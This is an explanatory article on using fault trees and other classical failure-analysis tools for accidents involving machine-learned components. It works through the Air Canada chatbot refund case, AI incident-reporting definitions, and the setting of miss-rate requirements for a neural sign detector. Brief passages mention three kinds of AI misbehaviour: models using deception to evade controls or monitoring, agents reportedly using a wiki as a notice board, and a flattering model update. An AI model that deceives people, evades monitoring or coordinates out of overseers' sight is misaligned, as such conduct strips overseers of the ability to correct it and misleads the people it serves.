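# Fault trees, five whys, fishbone diagrams and barrier analysis for failures involving machine-learned components

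## What the classical tools do, and what they assume about a component

Failure analysis is the branch of engineering that explains why a system broke down or did harm, and looks for ways it still might. Its standard tools come from twentieth-century factories, missile programmes, chemical works and nuclear plants, and accident investigators still use them. Engineers now build *learned components* into cars, medical devices and office software. These are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules somebody wrote, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images or the language model behind a chatbot. The tools' inventors did not have such parts in mind. When a learned component contributes to an accident, investigators usually use the old tools anyway, so it matters what those tools require of a part.

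Seven classical tools cover most practice: the fault tree, the event tree, the bow-tie diagram, barrier analysis, the events-and-causal-factors chart, the fishbone diagram and the five whys. The fault tree is the most exact, and its requirements are the easiest to see.

### The fault tree and its arithmetic

A fault tree begins with one undesired event, the *top event*, and works backwards from it to combinations of causes. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The nuclear industry's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large application of fault trees and event trees to catastrophic failure in a complex plant, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which mistakenly credits that industry with inventing fault trees. NASA dropped quantified risk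 analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986 because an early calculation had given such a poor chance of mission success, according to its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002).

*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the standard manual, came out of a course for staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In its method, the analyst first describes the system, sets its boundary and words the top event exactly. She then looks for the immediate causes of that event, one small step at a time, and joins them to it with gates. Any one of the lower events is enough for the upper one under an OR gate, while all of them have to occur under an AND gate. The branches end in *basic events*, causes that the analyst does not break down further.

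One of the handbook's examples has two pumps, either of which can supply a reactor with water, and a single valve that all the water has to pass. The top event, "no flow of water to reactor", occurs if the valve fails closed or if both pumps fail to run. That is an OR gate with an AND gate beneath it. Vesely and colleagues attach no numbers, so suppose that the valve fails closed with probability 0.001 and each pump fails to run with probability 0.02. If the pumps fail independently of each other, the AND gate takes the product:

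P(both pumps fail) = 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

The OR gate takes the sum:

P(no water) ≈ 0.001 + 0.0004 = 0.0014

Subtracting the chance that the valve and both pumps fail together gives the exact probability, 0.0013996. Analysts usually omit this correction. As long as the separate probabilities stay below 0.1, the plain sum overestimates the true value by no more than about ten per cent.

A *minimal cut set* is a smallest combination of basic events sufficient to cause the top event. The water supply has two minimal cut sets, failure of the valve alone and failure of both pumps together. They are easy to see from the plumbing, but finding them in a large tree takes calculation. Vesely and colleagues start from an untidy tree equivalent to (A + B + C) · (C + A·B), where A and B are the pump failures, C is the valve failure, + means OR and · means AND. Multiplying out produces terms such as A·C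 and B·C, which drop out because C alone is sufficient. This leaves C + A·B. Trees that express the same failure logic have the same minimal cut sets, however they are drawn.

The product rule holds only if the pumps fail independently. If they don't, the AND gate needs the probability that the first fails times the probability that the second fails *given* that the first has. If the second pump always fails along with the first, the gate yields 0.02 and the top event comes to about 0.021, fifteen times the earlier figure. Vesely and colleagues warn that when every cut set has two or more members, calculated values may be far below the real ones and serve mainly for comparing designs. They say that if a naive calculation gives 10⁻¹⁶, the system will fail much sooner, in a way that nobody considered.

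The numbers at the leaves of a fault tree come from records of similar parts. For most hardware, Vesely and colleagues assume a constant failure rate per hour, λ. A standby pump tested every T hours is then out of service, on average, for a fraction λT/2 of the time. With one failure per 100,000 hours and a test every 720 hours, that fraction is 0.0036. For a smaller group of parts, they use a constant *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the part does not work when it is needed.

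### The other six tools

An *event tree* runs the other way, starting from an initiating event such as a leak. The analyst lists, in order, the safety systems and human actions that should respond to it. The tree forks at each one into success and failure, and each path through the tree is one possible course of the accident. Suppose the alarm fails one time in a hundred, and an operator who hears no alarm overlooks the leak half the time. The path where both fail then has a probability of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for each leak. The failure probability of a safety system often comes from its own fault tree.

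A *bow-tie* diagram, named for its shape, has a fault tree on its side to the left of the top event and an event tree to the right. It seems to go back to the chemical company ICI in the late 1970s, though its early history is poorly documented, and the oil company Shell made it common practice in the 1990s. Its users usually leave out the gates. On a single page, they draw a line from each threat through the top event to each consequence, and mark the *barriers* on these lines. A barrier is a measure that can on its own stop a threat from reaching the top event, or stop the top event from causing harm.

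*Barrier analysis* applies the same idea to an accident that has already happened. It grew out of 1960s research that treated an injury as a harmful transfer of energy to a person, and American nuclear agencies made it a routine for investigators in the 1970s. The investigator starts with a hazard, a target and the barriers that should have kept them apart. In a training example from the US Department of Energy's *DOE Accident Prevention and Investigation Program Update* (2019), the hazard is a 13.2-kilovolt cable and the target is a man working as a pipefitter. The investigator establishes how each barrier performed and, if it failed, why. The method suits processes in which somebody deliberately put the barriers in place and defined what each was to prevent, according to the Department of Energy's *Causal Analysis* (2024), a standard for its own sites.

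When the order of events is in doubt, investigators draw an *events-and-causal-factors chart*, a method that comes from transport accident investigation in the 1970s. They collect logs, records and testimony, set out the events in sequence, and attach to each event the conditions that surrounded it. Guidance circulated through NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American power grid, describes the finished chart as a picture of how events and causal factors are related. The method takes a lot of time. The US Department of Energy recommends it for complex problems and equipment failures, and the department's *Accident and Operational Safety Analysis* (2012) covers it alongside barrier analysis.

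The *fishbone diagram* needs much less evidence. Kaoru Ishikawa, an engineer at the University of Tokyo, developed it for quality control in Japanese industry from the 1940s on. A group writes the unwanted effect at the head of the fish, draws a bone for each broad category of cause (usually people, machines, materials, methods, measurement and environment), and adds whatever possible causes its members can think of to each bone. The result is a list of possible causes sorted by category. The diagram has no gates or probabilities, and it doesn't distinguish guesses from established facts.

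Taiichi Ohno, who built up Toyota's production system, taught the *five whys*. Investigators ask why a problem occurred, then ask the same question about each answer until they reach a cause they can change. In Ohno's example, a machine stopped because an overload had blown a fuse. The overload came from a dry bearing, the bearing was dry because the oil pump drew too little oil, the pump drew too little because its shaft was worn, and the shaft was worn because metal scrap got in where there was no strainer. Replacing the fuse would have restarted the machine only for a while, so the lasting fix was to fit a strainer. The method produces a single chain of causes with a single end, and critics object to this.

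### Before the accident and after it

Vesely and colleagues divide methods into inductive ones, which start with a supposed fault and work forward to its effects, and deductive ones, which start with a failed state and work back to its possible causes. They class accident investigations, such as that of the loss of the *Titanic*, as deductive. A fault tree also works back from a failure, even when a designer draws it years before anything goes wrong.

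The designer wants the fault tree to show every credible route to the top event, with a probability for each, so that she can spend money on the worst. The investigator starts after the top event has happened and works down the branches, ruling out those that the evidence excludes. She can use the designer's probabilities to decide where to look first. In the water supply, the valve accounts for 0.001 of the total probability of 0.0014, so before any inspection there is about a 71 per cent chance that the valve caused the failure.

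That ranking is limited by what the tree includes. Vesely and colleagues stress that a fault tree contains only the faults its author judged most credible. An investigator who rules out every branch has learned that the tree omitted the real cause.

### Hardware, written software and trained networks

Engineers divide failures into two kinds. They can describe the timing of a *random failure* only with a probability. Bearings wear and capacitors dry out, and some of a thousand identical pumps fail this year, but nobody can say which. A *systematic failure* recurs whenever the same conditions recur because its cause lies in the design, so replacing the part with an identical one does not help.

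Software fails only systematically. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost about forty seconds into its flight in June 1996 because of guidance code reused from Ariane 4. The code converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format that could hold only small values. The number had always fitted on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 flew a different path and the conversion overflowed. The main unit and its backup ran the same code, so both shut down, although no part had worn out.

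A neural network is software too, but its behaviour is determined mostly by numbers called weights, which are set by training rather than written by a person. The network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and repeatedly multiplies and adds them using the weights to produce another list of numbers, such as a score for "pedestrian". The weights start out random. A training program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would shrink the error. It then moves all the weights a tiny step in the better direction and goes on to the next example. After many rounds, the engineers freeze the weights and install the network.

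A reviewer can check a line of code that makes a car brake when an obstacle is closer than ten metres against a requirement. A weight of 0.037 in a neural network can't be checked this way because it has no comparable meaning. It affects the output for almost any image, and the score for a pedestrian depends on the joint effect of very many weights, most of which also affect the scores for lamp posts and shadows.

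A network with frozen weights gives the same output for the same input, apart from rounding differences, so its errors are systematic. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, but the software around it commonly draws one at random. The same question can therefore get a good answer once and a harmful one later, though this randomness is part of the design rather than a result of wear.

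### Three assumptions

Every box in a fault tree stands for something that either has occurred or has not. Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2023), in *PFL*, formalize this by giving a basic event the value 1 if the part has failed and 0 if it works. The gates turn these values into a 1 or a 0 for the top event. The analyst therefore needs a clear line between working and failed. For hardware, the line comes from the specification. Vesely and colleagues can distinguish a tank that bursts below its rated pressure from one that bursts above it, because the rating is a number. The line was already less clear for the Ariane code, which did exactly what its programmers meant it to do, but for another rocket. It is less clear still for a pedestrian detector. If the detector gives a child in a carnival costume a score of 0.48 where 0.50 counts as a detection, nothing in it has broken,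 and nobody can put a number on the range of scenes for which it is rated. With language models, an error may also be hard to notice, because such systems can fail in ways that hide the fault in the output, as Jackson and colleagues point out.

The arithmetic also assumes that a part has a stable probability of failure. The Department of Energy says a causal analysis should explain how failure emerged from "a normally stable and reliable system". Hand-written software also fits this assumption poorly, because how often a bug causes a failure depends on how often the inputs that trigger it occur. The failure rate therefore depends on both the code and its *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the inputs it meets in use. The same is true of a network. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand by day and one in twenty by night. If a tenth of its encounters happen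 at night, it misses 0.59 per cent of pedestrians overall. If half do, it misses 2.55 per cent, more than four times as many, with the same weights. There is disagreement over whether a fault tree should include such a figure for a network at all.

The last assumption is that causes can be broken down into smaller causes. The event "pump fails to run" can be broken down into failures of the shaft, the bearing and the motor, each of which can fail in its own ways. The analyst stops where she has data or where further detail would not change the decision. Hand-written software fitted this assumption well enough. The Ariane inquiry could name the conversion that overflowed, explain why its developers had left it unprotected, and recommend a repair. When a network misses a pedestrian, an investigator can rerun the miss as often as she likes, and every multiplication will be correct. She finds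 no smaller part below the event "network gives wrong output" that failed while its neighbours worked. She can still break down the work done around the network, such as the choice of training examples, the tests before release, and the decision to set the threshold at 0.50.

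## Choosing the top event when a generative model's output causes harm

When a pressure vessel bursts, the investigator hardly has to choose a top event, because the rupture happened at a particular moment, left debris and was plainly a failure. A chatbot's harmful answer may leave no such trace. It can be fluent, polite and within every limit its developers set, and still cost one reader money but not another, because of what the first reader was about to do.

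The engineering definition of "failure" gives an investigator little help in choosing the top event. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) adopts the standard definition, in which a failure is the end of a system's ability to perform a required function, or its inability to perform within specified limits. It treats safety separately, because a system that meets its specification can still do harm. An investigator who looks only for a failure may find none, and still has to decide which event the tree should explain. There are at least four candidates: the model produced a false statement, the system delivered it, a person relied on it, or a person suffered harm.

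### Four trees for one refund

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, while on Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, Moffatt asked its support chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that passengers who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline accepts no claims once travel is complete. Moffatt bought a ticket that day and a return ticket on 16 November, applied for the reduced fare on 17 November, and got no refund after months of emails. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02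 with interest and fees.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The words may have come from a language model or from a script that somebody typed in. Only the lowest part of the tree depends on this, and six events are enough for the rest:

- F: the chatbot composes the false answer
- U: no check, such as a filter on the chatbot's output, stops the answer
- L: the passenger books without seeing the rule on the linked page
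- T: the airline's telephone agent does not mention the rule
- R: the airline refuses to honour the answer afterwards
- H: the telephone agent gives the same false rule

T is included because Moffatt also telephoned the airline on 11 November to ask how large the discount was. There is no evidence that the agent said anything about claiming the discount later. The decision does not establish whether the call came before the first booking, but the call did come before the second.

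| Top event | Minimal cut sets | Who enters the tree |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot produced a false refund rule | F | The chatbot's makers and whoever supplied its text |
| The false rule reached a passenger | F·U | Also the staff who check and release web content |
| The passenger booked in reliance on it | F·U·L·T | Also the passenger and the telephone agent |
| The passenger lost money | F·U·L·T·R and H·L·R | Also the staff who handle refunds |

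If the top event is the false statement itself (F), the investigator looks only for causes of F. Either somebody supplied the wrong text or the chatbot misstated the right text, and either is enough to produce F. Every cause then lies with the chatbot. Air Canada's defence came close to this position. The tribunal understood the airline to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The airline also planned its repair around F. Its representative admitted to "misleading words" and said the company had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

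When the top event is delivery of the output, the fault tree includes the airline's own checking. The tribunal found the airline at fault on this point because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

If reliance is the top event, the passenger's conduct becomes one of its causes. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site, and the tribunal answered that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. Both can be true. L belongs in the minimal cut set because reading the linked page would have broken the chain of events, but its inclusion doesn't establish whether the passenger ought to have read the page, since a fault tree doesn't assign blame.

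Only the tree for the financial loss includes the refusal to refund. If the airline had honoured the false answer on its website, Moffatt would have lost no money. The rule, as the tribunal summarises it, did not automatically lead to a refusal, because Moffatt first applied a day before the return flight, when travel was not yet complete. This tree also includes a path to the loss that does not involve the chatbot, in which a telephone agent gives the wrong rule.

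Moffatt's legal claim can be drawn as a fault tree with liability as the top event and an AND gate beneath it, because Moffatt had to prove every element to win: that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that damage resulted. The tribunal could decide the case without asking why the chatbot composed the answer, but an engineer would have to start with that question.

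The longer cut sets are more likely than the small product of their five probabilities suggests, because the events are not independent. The more fluent a false answer is, the less likely readers are to follow the link, so the linked page protects fewer of them. Suppose half of all readers ignore a link on a web page, but nine in ten ignore it when the text around it already seems to answer their question. The probability used for L at the AND gate should then be 0.9, not 0.5.

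### Definitions that fix the event in advance

Reporting rules often determine the top event before an investigation begins. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) proposed defining an *AI incident* as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Several later schemes have adopted this definition. The harms are injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the OECD's definition of an *AI hazard* as an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Under these definitions, the false answer on Moffatt's screen was a hazard. It became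 part of an incident when Moffatt lost the money, if losing a few hundred dollars counts as harm to property.

The EU AI Act defines a narrower term, *serious incident*. It applies when an AI system malfunctions or is involved in an incident, and the result, directly or indirectly, is a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

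The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), written for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, explains what "directly or indirectly" means. An incident counts as a cause if, without it, the harm would not have occurred in the form it did, or probably would not have. In one example, a system misreads a medical image, which leads a physician to make a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient. The misreading still counts as a cause, even though the physician made the diagnosis. The Commission excludes harm due to unexpected use or unexpected errors by users. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026 on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The reporting duty that the guidance explains starts on 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for the rest.

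If exactly one minimal cut set in a fault tree has occurred, every event in it passes the Commission's test, because removing any one of them would have prevented the top event. In Moffatt's case, both the chatbot's false answer and the refusal to refund pass. The test can therefore show that the chatbot belongs in the tree, but it cannot single out the chatbot as the cause. It is also unreliable when two cut sets occur together. If the telephone agent had repeated the false rule, Moffatt would have lost the money without the chatbot, and the chatbot's answer would fail the test even though it was false and Moffatt relied on it.

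Both definitions have a drawback as top events because they name a cause. An analyst must decide that the AI system led to the harm before establishing that an AI incident has occurred, but the analysis is supposed to find out whether it did. The definitions also differ on systems that work as designed. The OECD includes harm from the mere *use* of a system. The Commission's draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, so a fluent answer within specification might not qualify, although the draft also lists "unexpected system behaviour" as an example.

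In California, one kind of reportable event requires no harm. A developer must report when one of its most advanced models uses deception to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York has adopted the same definition. This rule covers events that a harm-based definition misses, but "deception" is already an explanation of what the model did.

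### The root-cause analysis in the EU's Code of Practice

Providers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models have a separate duty under the AI Act to report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code, whose final text on safety is *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The eighth of the nine items in a report under the Code is a root-cause analysis. It must describe the model outputs that directly or indirectly led to the incident and the factors that contributed to their generation, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. The dates, the harm and its victims, and the chain of events are separate items.

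Moffatt's loss is far too small to be a serious incident, but if it were one, the root-cause analysis under this division would cover F and U, while the unread page, the telephone call and the refused refund would go under the chain of events. A provider could complete the analysis without asking why the airline kept the money. That is reasonable for a company that controls the model and little else, but anyone who reads its "root cause" as the root cause of the *harm* will overestimate the model's part in it.

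Providers must file an initial report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, but it can omit the analysis. They then file updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident. The final report, which must include the analysis, is due within 60 days after that. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once corrective measures are in place, so a provider may finish the analysis after the repair.

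The Code does not prescribe a method for root-cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues criticised its third draft because the EU had described neither how to conduct such an analysis nor what information to base it on. The final text partly addresses the second point. The Commission added a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the template's fields, which are the same as the Code's nine items. Providers have begun to report incidents. In September 2026 a Commission spokesman confirmed that the Commission had received a report from OpenAI about agents that had used a German wiki as a notice board, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso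 de una web* (2026).

### Does "harmful output" have a boundary?

Harm comes in degrees, so "harmful output" has no clear boundary, but a fault tree needs a top event that either happened or did not. A sceptic may therefore argue that none of these choices matters much.

Regulators distinguish degrees of harm by setting thresholds. Under the Commission's draft, harm to health is serious if, for example, it puts the person in hospital. Damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the loss should in any case exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price. An investigator can also use thresholds, drawing one tree for "a patient needed hospital treatment" and another for "a patient died". The two trees will share most of their lower branches.

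A threshold still needs a baseline. Moffatt's loss was the difference between the price paid and a bereavement fare of about $380 each way. Moffatt had heard that figure on the telephone, and Air Canada offered no evidence against it. The decision put the loss at $650.88, but the fares and taxes it itemises give $670.88, and two errors of ten dollars each account for the difference.

Disagreement between raters is harder to deal with. Sidhu and colleagues observe that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, keeps several classification schemes side by side for that reason. Suppose two reviewers each mark 10 of 100 chatbot answers as harmful, but only 5 answers are on both lists. They agree on 90 answers, which sounds good until one works out that two people picking ten answers each at random would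 agree on 82 on average. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

An agreement score of 1 would mean the reviewers agreed perfectly, and 0 would mean they agreed no more than chance would predict. The top event "harmful answer" occurred 5 times if both reviewers must agree and 15 times if one is enough, so any probability calculated for it is uncertain by a factor of three before anyone has looked at a cause. The same reviewers would seldom disagree about a top event such as "customer paid more than the published fare".

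Some harms exist only across many outputs. One of the Commission's examples is a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. Each refusal may look defensible, and under the draft, interference with rights is reportable only if it happens on a large scale. Suppose the threshold is 100 wrongful refusals among 1,000 applicants. A fault tree can have a gate that opens when any 100 of 1,000 events occur, but it then has about 6 × 10¹³⁹ minimal cut sets, none of which explains the harm. If the system wrongly refused 300 people, no single refusal passes the Commission's test, because the other 299 would still have met the threshold.

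The remedy is to make the pattern the top event, with a rate and a period, such as "between January and June, the lender refused applicants from this district twice as often as others with the same finances". The causes below it then include the training data and the cut-off score. The same approach suits OpenAI's update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025, which made the model overly flattering. The top event would be the change in the model's replies after that release, which an investigator can explain, because a single compliment is not an incident. Ezell and colleagues recount OpenAI's own hypothesis that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination, which a fault tree would show as an AND gate.

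Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. For a fault tree, the answer depends on the tree's purpose. An analyst who wants the probability of the failure per conversation has to count every passenger who received the false rule, but one tree is enough to explain why the rule was there.

### Wording the top event

A usable top event is observable, dated and free of causes. It is observable if a receipt, a log or a medical record can establish it without anyone having to infer what a person was thinking or inspect the model's internals. The investigator needs the date or period to know which version of the system to examine and which records to secure. The top event should leave out causes because naming the one suggested by the first account of the accident would exclude branches for other possible causes.

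By these criteria, production and reliance are poor top events for Moffatt's case. Nobody outside Air Canada could tell whether a model had composed the answer, and the tribunal had to infer reliance from Moffatt's word and conduct. Both belong inside the tree, and the financial loss is a better top event: "On 8 February 2023, a passenger who had flown after a death in the family was still more than $600 worse off than on the bereavement fare."

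That wording would not cover a passenger who saw the false answer, followed the link and lost nothing. The Code calls such a case a near miss, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) counts near misses as incidents alongside events that did harm. For near misses, the better top event is the delivery of the false answer: "On 11 November 2022, Air Canada's website showed a customer a refund rule that contradicted the airline's policy." A screenshot proves that this happened, and because the sentence names the website rather than the chatbot, the investigator also has to check whether a static page carried the same mistake.

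## Giving a neural network a failure probability in a fault tree

After defining the top event, an analyst works down to its causes. In a system with a learned component, these eventually include an event such as "network misses the sign". For a pump failure, she would use a probability from the records of similar pumps. Engineers disagree about whether she should assign any probability to the network's failure.

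### The dispute over the number

In civil aviation, safety assessors set a numerical limit on how often a piece of hardware may fail, but they set none for conventional software. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the guidelines for airborne software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. They require a more rigorous development process when the consequences of failure are more severe, and the recommended practice leaves software errors out of quantitative fault trees.

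Khlaaf counts fault trees among the hardware methods that do not suit AI-based systems, because engineers developed these methods for random failures. In her view, measuring software through random failures is technically infeasible and does nothing to uncover the design faults that cause systematic failures. She also explains why aviation's substitute for a failure probability does not carry over to AI-based systems. A model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, and much of what gives engineers confidence in hand-written software, such as mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, either does not work on trained models or has no mature equivalent.

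That second point weakens the case for leaving the network's failure probability out of the tree. Aviation could omit a failure probability for software because it trusted the development process. If no process can give the same confidence in a network, regulators need other evidence, and Pai expects them to require numerical targets for learned components alongside process rigour. The European regulator EASA proposed linking the two in a 2024 concept paper.

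In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) take the most relaxed position. They grant that learned components have faults of their own, for example in the training set or the learning algorithm. But they argue that such faults can only raise the rate of wrong outputs, and that most hand-written software also fails by giving a wrong output for some input. They conclude that "there is nothing different about the failure analysis of an ML component". A fault tree can therefore label the component's failure like any other software failure, but this doesn't determine the probability to assign to it. Salay and colleagues are cautious about that probability because a developer's error rate is only a statistical estimate. Even a perfect estimate gives the rate over an endless run of inputs, so a car may experience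 a different rate over the limited number it receives.

An analyst can also draw the tree without assigning probabilities. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, do this for a hospital where a model marks lesions on scans. In their tree, an AND gate joins the model's wrong output to the physicians' failure to notice it. They rate risk by multiplying expert scores from 1 to 10 for how often a failure occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect. A model of unknown robustness gets 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, twice the score of any other entry. The values are only illustrative, and they doubt whether multiplying such scores reflects the true risk. The scores help a clinic decide where to add checks, but an analyst cannot combine them with a scanner's failure rate at a gate.

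### A probability for a deterministic network

A network with frozen weights will miss tomorrow the image that it misses today, so the network itself contributes no chance. Pai places the chance in the inputs:

P(wrong output) = Σ 1(x) · P(x), summed over all possible inputs x

Here 1(x) is 1 if the network gets input x wrong and 0 otherwise, and P(x) is the probability that x is the next input under the operational profile. So the analyst adds up the probabilities of all the inputs the network gets wrong.

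Suppose a network misreads only three images, which occur in use with probabilities of 0.0005, 0.0003 and 0.0002. Its failure probability is their sum, 0.001. This figure depends on both the network and the operational profile, which is how often each input occurs in use, so a supplier who quotes it without the profile has given an incomplete specification.

This answers half of Khlaaf's objection, since a systematic failure can have a well-defined frequency if the conditions that provoke it have one, as they do here. The other half stands because the sum covers all the failing inputs without identifying them. Two networks with the same total may fail on quite different scenes, and an engineer needs to know which inputs fail to repair either network.

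### From a safety target to a miss rate per image

Pai builds a fault tree for an emergency braking system that warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft when it approaches a No Entry sign. A camera films the scene ahead, a network looks for the sign in each image, and a simple rule confirms the sign if the network has found it in enough images. A controller then raises the alert. Pilots still rely mainly on their own eyes to spot the sign, so losing the alert counts as a minor failure, for which the regulations tolerate a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The fault tree allots part of this failure budget, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to the learned component. Because a flight meets two such signs on average, Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000. He enters the component as a basic event labeled insufficient performance rather than random hardware failure, and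 acknowledges that this departs from the recommended practice.

The rule uses twelve images, a number that depends on how far away the camera can detect the sign and how much room the aircraft needs to stop. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, an aircraft covers about 46 metres in the three seconds allowed for the pilot's reaction, then 20 metres while braking as hard as it can. If detection has to begin 85 metres from the sign, that leaves about 19 metres for detection, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds.

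The rule confirms a sign if the network has found it in at least six of the twelve images, so the component misses the sign when the network misses seven or more. Suppose the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of missing the sign then follows the binomial formula:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images the network misses. For p = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the whole sum is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. The sum reaches the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p ≈ 0.124. Pai therefore treats 0.124 as the highest tolerable miss rate per image and requires 0.1, to leave a margin.

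The result is sensitive to modelling choices. Pai revises an earlier analysis of the system by Dmitriev and colleagues, who used a different distribution, arrived at a miss rate of up to 0.19, and counted five detections as confirmation. In the binomial formula, their figures give 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, twice the target. Requiring fewer detections also makes false positives more likely, but Pai leaves these out by assuming that nothing else in the scene could be mistaken for a No Entry sign. He concedes that his requirements are too optimistic until he has dealt with false positives.

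The next step is to work out how many test images would show that a network meets the requirement. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an error rate measured on η independent samples lies further than ε from the true rate:

P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2 · e^(−2ηε²)

Pai sets ε to half the distance between 0.124 and 0.1, which is 0.012, and accepts one chance in a thousand of a larger discrepancy. Solving for η gives ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²), or 26,393 images. The inequality holds for any distribution of the data, so the sample size it gives is pessimistic. The normal approximation he mentions as an alternative would need about 6,800 images at the same tolerance and confidence.

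Either number is feasible for a test programme, which makes the derivation attractive. By the same inequality, measuring a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ directly, to within 10⁻⁴, would take 380 million samples. The six-out-of-twelve rule allows the component to meet a demanding target with a network that meets only a modest one, but only if the network's failures on the twelve images are independent.

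### Twelve images of the same sign

Misses in the twelve images are not independent. If the images fill the 1.2 seconds, they are a tenth of a second apart, and the aircraft moves about a metre and a half between them. The sign, the light and the dirt on the lens hardly change. A network that misses the sign in one image will probably miss it in the next, because its input is nearly the same and it has no randomness.

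In the extreme case, the network either finds the sign in all twelve images or misses it in all twelve. Twelve images are then no better than one, and a miss rate of 0.1 per image means that the component misses one sign in ten. For a milder, more realistic case, suppose that the sun is low behind the sign on one approach in a hundred (a triggering condition, in automotive safety terms), and that the network then misses the sign in 90 per cent of images. On all other approaches, it misses the sign in 9.2 per cent of images, independently. The average miss rate over all images is still 0.1.

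| How the misses fall | Miss rate per image | Share of signs missed | Relative to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1 | 0.00005 | a quarter |
| Mostly independently, but in bulk on 1 approach in 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 50 times |
| All twelve together or none | 0.1 | 0.1 | 500 times |

All three networks would pass a test of the per-image requirement. A network whose misses are fully correlated would need a miss rate of 0.0002 per image to meet the target, 620 times lower than the 0.124 that the binomial formula allows.

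Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated and that his model's central condition therefore fails. He defends the model by saying that he uses it to set requirements, not to show that a network meets them. Engineers have to verify the component on real, correlated sequences against every requirement on his list, including the ceiling of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the component as a whole. He expressly rules out using the binomial assumptions for this verification.

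This rule is sound for testing, but following it loses most of the benefit the derivation seemed to offer. Pai writes that the requirements meet the safety target by construction, but for the figure of 0.1 this is true only if the misses are independent. The ceiling on the component's failure probability is the requirement that protects the aircraft, and engineers have to count approaches, not images, to check it. If a component has a failure probability of p, the chance that it completes n independent approaches without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that p is below 2 × 10⁻⁴, this chance has to fall to 0.05 when p equals 2 × 10⁻⁴, which takes about 15,000 approaches to a sign without a miss. If there is one miss, it takes about 23,700. The 26,393 images have a similar problem, because Hoeffding's inequality requires independent samples, and twelve images from each of 2,200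 approaches are not 26,393 independent samples.

### Estimating the number from the finished network

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) estimate a finished classifier's *probability of misclassification per input*, the chance that it gives the next input a wrong label. They want the estimate to reflect how the classifier behaves on inputs near each known example, as well as on the example itself, because a small change to an image can change the label a network gives it.

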